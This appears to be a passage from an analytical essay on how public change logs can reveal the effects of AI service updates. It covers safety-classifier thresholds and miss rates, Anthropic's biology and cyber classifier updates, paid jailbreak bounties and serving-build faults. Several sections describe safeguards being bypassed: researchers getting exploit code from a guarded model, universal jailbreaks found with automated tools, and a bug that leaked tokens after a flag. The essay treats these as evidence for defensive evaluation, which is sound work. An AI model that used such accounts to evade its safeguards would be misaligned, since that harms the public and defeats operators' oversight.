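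A threshold can also change without any visible effect on users. If each new score is the square root of the old one, the operator can raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.71 and users will see no difference. In practice, retraining also changes how requests rank. A question about vaccine production might drop from 0.8 to 0.2 while a disguised request for a toxin rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and old scores could then not be converted to new ones. The log should therefore record a hash of the classifier's weights next to the threshold. When that hash changes, a verifier's knowledge of the effect of a 0.50 threshold is out of date.

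In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic deal with this by setting the threshold of each successive classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. A refusal rate means much the same for any classifier, unlike a raw score. But the WildChat rate is only a rough guide to live traffic, where two systems calibrated this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries. The two systems guarded different models, and customers may well ask different things from WildChat's users.

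A service may also have several thresholds with different functions. In the final design of Cunningham and colleagues, all traffic is screened by a probe, a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity and needs very little compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted combination of the two scores. Raising the probe's threshold would send fewer requests to the larger classifier, so some requests that it would have stopped could get through. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models, in which requests that score between two thresholds go to a model that needs more compute. Widening the range between those thresholds increases the compute used. If a log entry gives a threshold's old and new values but doesn't name the stage, it could describe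 a large change in refusals or mainly a change in the operator's computing bill.

### Entry B on ten million requests a day

Suppose the service in entry B receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. The first two columns below apply the invented error rates for thresholds of 0.50 and 0.70. The third shows what might have happened if the operator had retrained the classifier instead of raising the threshold.

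| | Old classifier at 0.50 | Old classifier at 0.70 | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 95% | 88% | 94.8% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests caught | 950 | 880 | 948 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 120 | 52 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 99,990 | 19,998 | 19,998 |
| Total flags | 100,940 | 20,878 | 20,946 |
| Fall in total flags | | 79% | 79% |

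The operator could announce either change as "79% fewer flags". The first lets 70 more harmful requests through every day, which more than doubles the misses, while the second lets through only two more. Someone who counted the flags exactly still couldn't tell which change the operator had made, because the two totals differ by 68 and a daily count of about 20,900 varies by roughly 145 through chance alone.

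A formula shows why the total contains so little information about misses. If N is the number of requests, h the harmful share, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate, then

flags = N × [h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f]

In this example h is 0.0001, so harmful requests can contribute at most 1,000 flags a day. A classifier that missed every harmful request and flagged 0.2% of harmless ones would also reduce flags by 80%. When harmful requests are this rare, the number of flags depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

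A 79% fall in flags therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that misses have risen substantially. But if the log shows that the threshold moved and the classifier's hash stayed the same, the verifier can rule out the third column and knows that misses either rose or stayed level.

The operator could mislead readers even more by saying, truthfully, that its flags had become more than four times as accurate. The share of flags that are on harmful requests rises from about 0.9% at a threshold of 0.50 to 4.2% at 0.70, but the same change more than doubles the misses.

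The higher threshold may still be the right choice. Each day it lets through 79,992 more harmless requests and 70 more harmful ones, or about 1,140 harmless requests for each harmful one. Most people would accept that trade if the harmful requests were for insulting limericks, but few would if they were for nerve agents.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users the errors affect. Suppose biology questions make up 2% of the traffic and account for all the false positives. If the overall false positive rate is 1%, the classifier acts on half of all harmless biology questions. If the rate is 0.2%, it acts on a tenth of them. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports separate false positive rates for different sets of harmless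 prompts, including "hard negatives", which are harmless but easy to mistake for harmful ones. A biology teacher would learn little from a single rate without a description of the test set.

### The biology classifier of August 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's tests had suggested that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Starting with a very broad classifier let the company release the model weeks or months earlier than if it had refined its safeguards first. The service passes each blocked request to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Since the August update, that model has been Claude Opus 5.

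This affected users with harmless requests. In the week of the launch, the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, the same question received a normal answer.

Anthropic announced a new classifier in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026). Over several weeks, the company rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about lab results, symptoms or coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine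 or weapons.

Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research with both good and bad uses, but it published no miss rate for the old classifier or the new one.

If harmful requests are rare among biology questions, an 85% fall is compatible with a higher, lower or unchanged miss rate, so the figure does not suggest that misses rose. There is some reason to expect that the miss rate changed little. Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which can reduce false positives without adding misses, as in the third column of the worked example. Its diagram also shows the boundary moving through a "safety margin", a band of very likely harmless requests that the company had blocked as a precaution. But the diagram has no scale, so a reader can't tell whether the newly allowed requests include no harmful ones,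 one in a million or one in a thousand.

The word "generally" narrows this down only a little. It is decent evidence that the classifier didn't fail completely, because a company that ran the check would probably have noticed. But it is as consistent with a classifier that catches 90% of harmful requests as with one that catches 99.9%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first would miss 100 and the second would miss only one. Anthropic could have removed most of this uncertainty by publishing both classifiers' miss rates on the same set of harmful requests, with a description of the set.

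Without such figures, coverage focused on the fall in fallbacks. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reported that Anthropic was "cutting blocked questions by about 85%" and called the change a careful bet. Her readers could see what users stood to gain but couldn't judge how much extra risk, if any, the company had accepted.

Even if readers knew the classifier's miss rate, they could not tell how often Fable 5 gives dangerous help, because Anthropic has trained the model to decline dangerous tasks if a request gets past the classifier. The company also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. A false positive is less disruptive than the word "blocked" suggests, since the user still gets an answer from Opus 5.

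### The cyber classifier of June 2026

Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had published almost the opposite selection of facts about another classifier. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic suspended both models and trained a classifier to stop the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls.

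The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but the company did not say by how much. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the change.

| | Cyber classifier, 30 June | Biology classifier, 7 August |
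|---|---|---|
| False alarms | More frequent, no figure | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| Harmful requests caught | Over 99% for one reported technique | "Still generally" triggers |
| Outsiders' part | CAISI tested old and new safeguards | Experts commented on the new rules |

The 99% figure implies a miss rate of less than 1% for only one technique, and attackers have good reason to try others. By Anthropic's account, this technique was also not especially dangerous, since it gave access to routine defensive work and several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The figure shows that Anthropic closed a known gap, but it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a more serious attack.

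Even this result is hard to interpret without a false positive rate. A classifier could stop 99% of attempts by recognizing the technique, or by blocking most requests that mention bugs. Both classifiers would have the same success rate, but programmers would find the second almost unusable. Anthropic's admission that false alarms had increased suggests that the new classifier is somewhat indiscriminate, but doesn't show how often it blocks harmless requests.

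Testing by a government body is valuable because the operator is then not the only judge of its own work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Because that verdict applies equally to both versions, a reader cannot use it to work out what difference the change made. The words are also Anthropic's summary, though Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, presents them as the researchers' own description. If CAISI had published the catch rates it found before and after the change, a reader could have compared them.

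An operator can reduce its false positives without improving the classifier, by changing what it counts as harmful. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, reports that the newest cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now have the model search for software vulnerabilities, though not write attacks that exploit them. In June, Anthropic had listed the search for vulnerabilities among the ambiguous requests that it meant to block, so some of the blocks it now counts as errors seem to have been correct under the earlier rules. Such a change may be sensible, but a verifier can compare the two rates only if the log also records which definition applied to each.

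### Error rates from the Constitutional Classifiers research

Anthropic's researchers have published much more about their experimental classifiers than the company did about either update. Sharma and colleagues set the first version, a prototype, to catch as much as possible and invited outsiders to attack it for prizes of up to $15,000. Roughly 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical to deploy.

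The improved version, which guarded against requests about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. On a set of jailbreaks that differed from those in its training data, the guarded system blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. A reader can see evidence about both kinds of error, where each figure came from, and how uncertain it is. The 0.38-point increase represents only 19 conversations, so by chance alone the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

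The figures depend on the set of rules as well as the method. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%, more than four times the rate under the narrower rules.

The successor system ran for a month from 1 December 2025 in a shadow deployment, scoring live requests without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, a fall of 87%. But their paper also gives 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design, and from that figure the fall is only 32%. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The 0.38% is also a share of conversations rather than queries, and a conversation with many queries has more chances to trigger a refusal.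 The models and the rules differed as well. Anyone who saw only "0.38% → 0.05%" in a log would give the new design too much credit.

The researchers again paid people to try to break the system. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, and 13 in 695,000 on the older design. These are not miss rates, because an attack may take thousands of failed attempts to find and then work repeatedly.

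The difference between the systems is also less certain than the two rates suggest. If the new system were no better than the old one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The team also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between the two tests. The result favours the new system, but a verifier should not treat it as a measured fourfold improvement.

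### Why misses are hard to count

Outsiders can discover false positives quite easily. Users notice them and complain, as long as the service shows when a classifier has acted. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first chose not to show this for one group of Fable 5's safeguards. A researcher can also send a few thousand harmless questions and count the refusals. Misses are harder to discover because someone who receives instructions for a weapon is unlikely to report it. To measure misses, an outsider would have to send dangerous requests, which might breach the service's terms, and would need enough expertise to judge the answers. Public pressure on an operator therefore comes mostly from false positives.

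Operators also have trouble counting misses, because they are rare among the harmless requests. In the worked example, about 1 in 198,000 unflagged requests is harmful when the threshold is 0.50, and 1 in 83,000 when it is 0.70. If staff read 100,000 unflagged requests chosen at random, they would find an average of 0.5 harmful ones before the change and 1.2 after it, too few to show a difference. In a million requests, they would find about 5 before and 12 after. Another model could read that many, but if it wrongly flagged just 0.1% of them, staff would have to search for those 12 among 1,000 false alarms.

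An operator can measure the effect of a change with less work. When only the threshold moves, all the newly missed requests score between 0.50 and 0.70, and the operator has the scores. About 1 in 1,140 requests in that band is harmful, so a review of 10,000 would turn up about nine, enough for a rough estimate. After retraining, the operator can run the old and new classifiers on the same traffic and review the requests on which they disagree. It can also use a fixed test set. With 300 harmful prompts, a classifier that misses 5% would let through about 15 and one that misses 12% about 36, a difference too large to attribute to chance. An operator that has just changed its classifier should therefore know roughly how its misses changed on known kinds of harmful request.

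None of these methods finds attacks that both the old and new classifiers miss and that nobody has thought to include in a test set. The results also depend heavily on the choice of test questions. Sharma and colleagues gave their attackers ten questions. Four of the submitted jailbreaks got a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest. For the same classifier at the same threshold, a miss rate based on the easiest questions would be several times higher than one based on the hardest.

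A fixed test set also doesn't capture how attackers adapt. If each attempt to disguise a request had an independent chance of success equal to the miss rate, an attacker making ten attempts would get through at least once 40% of the time at a miss rate of 5%, and 72% of the time at 12%. But the attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each refusal. Once someone finds a wording that works, they can share it, and the miss rate for everyone who uses it may be close to 100%. None of this would appear in the log, because the operator has not changed the configuration.

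Even a long search by paid attackers can miss universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody in the bounty programme found any against one of their intermediate designs, but expert attackers outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. A published miss rate is therefore best understood as a result for certain attacks on a certain date, and it is likely to be too low for a determined attacker. It is still useful for comparing two classifiers if the operator tests both on the same attacks and serves the versions it tests.

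The classifier's error rates can also matter little if the software around it fails. During the 2025 bounty programme, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the flag. Fixing such an error changes neither the classifier nor its threshold, and a log might record the fix only as a new serving build with a different hash.

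## New serving builds: what a changed hash leaves unknown

Entry C records that the operator replaced a serving build whose hash begins 9f3c with one whose hash begins 41ab. It has neither the text that entry A provides nor the direction of change that entry B gives. A reader can't tell from the entry whether the new build, for example, doubles the service's speed or discards half of every conversation.

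### Why similar files get unrelated hashes

SHA-256 splits a file into blocks and mixes each block into a running value through 64 rounds of shifting, combining and adding bits. Well before the last round, every bit of the block has affected every bit of the running value, so flipping one input bit flips about half of the output bits. For example, "hello" and "Hello" differ by one bit, but their hashes, which begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3, match in only 3 of 64 characters. The hashes of two unrelated files would match in 4 on average.

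Cryptographic hash functions are designed to give similar files unrelated hashes. If similar files had similar hashes, a forger could adjust a malicious file little by little and watch its hash approach that of an approved one. Because of this design, the distance between two hashes does not measure how much the operator changed.

An operator can show which files in a build changed by hashing each one separately. If a build has 4,000 files and one hash changes, the verifier knows which file changed. But even an exact count of the changed bytes would be a poor guide to the importance of the change. On Intel processors, the short forms of the instructions "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by one bit, so a one-bit change could reverse a safety check. A new version of the compiler could also alter millions of bytes without changing any of the service's answers.

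### A new hash with the same answers

Compilers and packaging tools often write the date, the folder name or a random identifier into the files they produce. An operator that compiles the same source code twice can therefore get two different hashes for programs with identical instructions. If it recompiles every night, the log will fill up with entries like C even though the instructions stay the same.

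A verifier might try to identify these harmless entries by sending the same requests to both builds and comparing the answers, but this detects only changes that affect the answers. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) tested two programs in an imitation of an Apple service that turns a camera's raw data into an authenticated photograph. Both programs were in a transparency log, and the test client accepted any program listed there. They returned byte-for-byte identical files for 27 photographs, but one also kept about 48 KB of data derived from the image, a gradient of the kind used to adjust a model during training. From this gradient, the researchers could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph almost perfectly.

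Husain and Nguyen ran simulated servers and do not claim that Apple keeps such data. No number of test photographs could have exposed the difference between the builds, because it was in what the server stored. The extra work took little time compared with processing the image, so response times would not have revealed it either. Identical answers are therefore weak evidence that two builds protect privacy equally.

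### One hash, several behaviours

Two servers running the same build with the same weights and prompt can still answer the same question differently, even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token.

One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Many services calculate in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and it does so again when the program adds 0.0027.

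A GPU, the type of processor that runs most models, splits long sums among many small units. The split can depend on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the work, and the batch size, which is the number of requests they process together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds driver versions and library updates to these causes, and reports that the lack of "batch invariance" is a main reason most services seem random to their users. A request's batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

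Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this matters. They ran four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, at temperature zero, in 12 hardware arrangements: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They then repeated the runs at higher precision. The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 arrangements for two of the models. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500.

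| Model and test | Accuracy, BF16 | Answer length, BF16 | Accuracy, 32-bit | Answer length, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.15 points | 9,190 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.04 points | 2,774 tokens | 0.12 points | 139 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 points | 211 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 points | 53 tokens | 0 | 0 |

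The DeepSeek model, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, was much less stable than the other model. Yuan and colleagues found that its two most likely next tokens are often almost tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but under another arrangement "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers then continued from different words, which can happen at many points in a chain of thought thousands of tokens long.

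On the 500-problem test, the DeepSeek model's accuracy typically varied by only one percentage point, while the length of its answer to a given problem varied by thousands of tokens. Average accuracy can therefore stay nearly the same when a change of hardware produces very different answers. A different answer can be just as good, but a customer who asks a question once gets only one of them, so the average is of no use to that customer. The experiment covers small models, and larger commercial ones may vary less.

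Quantization also makes small numerical changes, but to the weights themselves. A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so converting from 16 bits to 4 shifts nearly every weight slightly. Serving software can do this as it loads the model. The hash of the weights file then stays the same, and the log shows only a new build or a changed setting.

Here too, average accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. A model might answer 800 of 1,000 medical questions correctly both before and after quantization, even though 40 of its correct answers have become wrong and 40 wrong ones have become right. If 30 of the 40 new errors concern doses for children, a paediatric clinic has a serious problem that the accuracy figure would not reveal. The operator can find it by comparing the two sets of answers question by question.

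Settings that the software fetches after it starts are a third way for one build to behave differently on two servers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which answers AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, has such settings. In July 2026, ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a new contents list for Apple's guide to the system. The list includes "runtime-configurable properties", assets distributed from the cloud, and an appendix on the programs whose configuration can change while they run. Some of these settings may be trivial, but a build's hash identifies their values only if the values are inside the build.

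An operator can log settings and hardware as well as the build. It can't usefully log the batch size, which changes from second to second, but it can remove most of its effect on the answers. Yuan and colleagues' method stores weights in 16 bits and does all the arithmetic in 32 bits. Other engineers have written GPU code that gives identical answers at any batch size, although according to *Stochastic CHAOS* such code is generally slower. An operator with a repeatable mode like this could run the old and new builds on the same requests and the same hardware, and attribute any difference in the answers to the build.

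### Three faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate faults in the software and settings used to run the models. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

The first fault began on 5 August, when the system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming feature, conversations of up to a million tokens. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to those servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once was likely to reach it again with each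 follow-up. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second came from a misconfiguration of the TPU servers on 25 August. An optimization sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and generated code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

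The history of the third fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software on TPUs occasionally lost the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround. The token was lost because the model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but Google's compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. With this mismatch in precision, different parts of the program could select different tokens as the most probable. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch. The engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

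They didn't know that the workaround had also been masking a second bug. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether it failed could also depend on which operations ran before or after it, or on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and believed that it had affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company never reproduced the problem on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there anyway.

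The company's checks missed all three. Its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

A complete public log would have listed each of these changes, and a reader would naturally have suspected the one dated 29 August. A log of serving builds alone might have listed only the rewrite, since an operator can change routing or a server setting without compiling anything. A reader could have learned nothing from the rewrite's hash about the compiler bug, which existed before the rewrite. Even with the source code, the reader would have seen a sensible repair and the removal of a workaround that seemed no longer necessary.

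Outsiders would also have struggled to find the routing fault by testing. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, a tester who started 100 separate conversations would have had about a 45% chance of never reaching one of them.

### What an operator could add to the hash

Source code is the most obvious addition. It lets a verifier search for code that stores users' conversations, for example, which is slow and requires expertise when only the compiled file is available. But nothing connects the published source to the hash in the log. An operator could publish one version and compile another, or compile the published version with an important part switched off.

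*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports a discrepancy of this kind. Each request to Apple's service includes a digital token showing that the device may use it, and in Apple's published source code, the server checks the token's signature. When the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros, the live service still answered. They conclude that the check exists but does not seem to be active, although someone relying on the source code would have believed that it was. Attackers gain little from this at present because they also need a second, valid token.

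A reproducible build links a hash to source code. The operator fixes everything that could vary between compilations, including the compiler's version, the order of files and the recorded date, so that anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file. A verifier can then compile it and compare hashes. If they match, the operator's build came from that source. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) says that reproducibility turns a measurement "from an opaque number into a meaningful one", since without it a user knows only that some fixed software is running.

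Reproducible builds also make the log more informative, because recompiling unchanged source no longer produces a new hash. Take the earlier assumption that 2 in 100 build changes do harm, and suppose that 60 of the 100 are harmless recompilations. With reproducible builds, those 60 entries disappear, so the verifier has 40 left to examine, and the chance that any one of them is harmful rises from 2% to 5%.

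A matching hash does not show that the source or the compiler is free of bugs. Anyone who had compiled Anthropic's August rewrite with the same version of Google's compiler would have reproduced the same build, including the bug.

Many operators keep their source secret or can't make their builds reproducible, but they can still publish build provenance, a signed record of how a build was made. The system that compiled the software records the source version, tools and instructions it used, and the hash of the result. This can expose an employee who compiles altered code on a laptop and puts the result into service. The record is useful even when it identifies the source only by a hash. If two builds have different hashes but their records list the same source and tools, the second is probably just a recompilation. The verifier has to trust whoever controls the signing key, who may be the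 operator.

A component list names the outside libraries in a build and their versions. A verifier can compare it with public lists of known security flaws. If only the library for GPU arithmetic has changed, the verifier can expect small numerical differences of the kind described above and test for those first. But this comparison can find only known flaws in named components. The operator's own code may appear as a single line, and the public lists can't include bugs that nobody has discovered yet, like the one in Google's compiler before it was found.

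A source diff comes closest to what entry A offers. It shows which lines changed, and sometimes that is enough to rule out an effect. For example, rewording an error message will not make the model worse at arithmetic. With a reproducible build of both versions, the verifier can also confirm that the diff is complete. But in large programs, the effect of a few changed lines often depends on unchanged code elsewhere, so the reader needs the whole source as well as the diff.

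For operators that will not publish any source code, *πCreds* (2026) proposes a scheme similar to Imamura's audits of secret code. A user accepts the audit's result only if the running service attests to the hash of the audited code. How much the user learns depends on what the auditing program can establish.

### Apple's published software

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) discloses more about its software than most AI services do. In its 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promised to record the measurements (hashes) of all code running on PCC in an append-only log and to publish the software image of every production build. A user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software in the log. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can download each release, run it on a Mac in a simulated server, and modify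 or debug it. Apple offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code on the system.

For entry C, Apple publishes the two files behind the hashes. A researcher can study how the files differ, which is much more informative than seeing only a 64-character hash for each. With enough effort, someone could look for hidden storage like the kind Husain and Nguyen built into their second program.

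Apple publishes source code for only some components. Dittmar and colleagues found that the builds are not reproducible and that the compiled files lack symbols, the names engineers give to functions and variables. Researchers must therefore infer what each part does from its machine instructions. The simulated server also runs demonstration models, so to test the model that users reach, Dittmar and colleagues had to work out the internal interfaces of Apple's devices and send requests through them.

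Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a log entry to publish the software, or less if the relevant updates are available sooner. Anthropic's routing fault had ended everywhere within 45 days. Under Apple's rule, an outsider could have seen the new hash on the first day but not received the software until after the fault had ended.

In June 2026, Apple began running some of its AI requests in Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all binaries (compiled files) for this system too, give researchers access to live servers in a special research mode, and update its security guide later in the year. Apple devices will still accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during the summer's test period, and MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) noted at the announcement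 that the set was not yet complete. The promise to publish therefore doesn't show that every safeguard was in place when the first users' requests arrived.

### The caching fault of 26 March 2026

A verifier with the full source, a reproducible build and a readable diff would be in roughly the same position as Anthropic's own engineers when they changed how Claude Code handles old reasoning.

Claude writes out its reasoning as it works on a programming task, and Claude Code normally keeps this in the conversation so that the reasons for each edit remain available to the model. To save money, Anthropic also stores a processed copy of recent conversations in a cache. The copy expires after a period of inactivity, and the service must then process the whole conversation again when the user returns. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to make this cheaper. If a session had been idle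 for more than an hour, Claude Code would delete the old reasoning once before continuing.

A bug deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of a task, even the reasoning behind that task disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it was doing what it did. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

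The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of a program), end-to-end tests (which run the whole product), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, and few tests include a pause that long. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was a test of message queuing that ran only inside the company. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

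Claude Code runs on the user's computer and calls the model through Anthropic's API, so this was not strictly a fault in a serving build. But a log that recorded the change by hash would have looked the same, and the lesson about reading code still applies. The source code that leaked on 31 March, five days after the change, may well have contained the bug. Anthropic thanks users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples, but does not mention anyone who found the bug by reading the code.

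Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This suggests that source diffs will become more informative as models improve and can see more of the surrounding code. However, this was only one bug, and Anthropic chose it because it already knew that something was wrong. Anthropic does not report how often the same reviewer flags correct changes, so readers cannot calculate a likelihood ratio for a warning from this result.

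### Rice's theorem and its limits

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of its input-output behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. This does not necessarily mean that nothing better is possible.

The proof starts by assuming a checker that can always decide whether a program will ever print a forbidden sentence. For any program P, a second program can run P silently and then print the sentence. The second program prints it only if P finishes, so the checker could decide whether any program finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the checker cannot exist. Rice showed that the same kind of argument works for every non-trivial property.

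The theorem is a weaker obstacle for an AI service than it sounds. It rules out any single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but a method may still give the right answer for some programs and return "don't know" for others. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, whereas a real server has a fixed amount of memory and limits the length of requests and answers, so a verifier could in principle try every possible request.

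Testing every possible request is impossible in practice. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible requests of exactly 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Proving that a service never gives dangerous help would also require a definition of "dangerous help" precise enough for a program to check, and nobody has written one. Reading the serving source wouldn't settle the question either, because the difference between a cautious model and a reckless one is in the weights, and much the same code can run both.

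A verifier looking at entry C may have a narrower question about whether the new build does the same thing as the old one. Engineers call this equivalence checking, and it is feasible for small, well-defined pieces of software. Chip designers routinely prove that an optimized circuit computes the same function as the original. In May 2026, Apple published mathematical proofs that its code for two cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, follows those standards. Such code is short compared with a serving system, and it can be checked against an exact specification.

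A computer can sometimes test a function on every possible input. A function that takes one BF16 number has only 65,536 possible inputs, and one that takes two has about 4.3 billion, which is still manageable. But a model adds up thousands of numbers at a time. A sum of 4,096 BF16 numbers has 2^65,536 possible inputs, which is too many to test, so an engineer would need a proof.

Strict equivalence is also the wrong test for much of the arithmetic in a model. A faster way of adding the same numbers usually adds them in a different order, which changes the last digit of the result, so a strict checker will correctly report that the two versions are not equivalent. An engineer could instead prove that the difference never exceeds some small amount. That proof would limit the error in each sum, but it wouldn't guarantee the same answers, because a tiny difference can change the model's next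 word from "know" to "have" when the two are almost tied.

The parts of a service that handle requests are more promising. The caching change was meant to follow a precise rule, which was to delete old reasoning at most once after each idle period. In a simplified model where each turn either follows an idle hour or does not, a session of ten turns has 1,024 possible patterns, and a program could check the rule against all of them in well under a second. The bug breaks the rule as soon as one idle hour is followed by two ordinary turns. An operator could publish such rules in its log next to the new hash, with proof that the build obeys them, but this would protect users only against failures that somebody thought to write a rule about.

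## Evaluation results attached to an entry

When nobody can predict a change's effect from the diff, the operator can measure it by running a set of test questions, called an evaluation suite, before and after the change. The operator then records both scores in the entry. Entry C might read "9f3c… → 41ab…, coding suite 70% → 67%". The scores give a reader information about behaviour that the hashes don't.

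How much evaluation results reveal depends on how the operator ran the test. A three-point drop in the score could mean that the new build is worse, that the operator tested the builds at different settings, or that the new build happened to get harder questions. An unchanged score could mean that the build is fine or that the test suite was too small to show a problem.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

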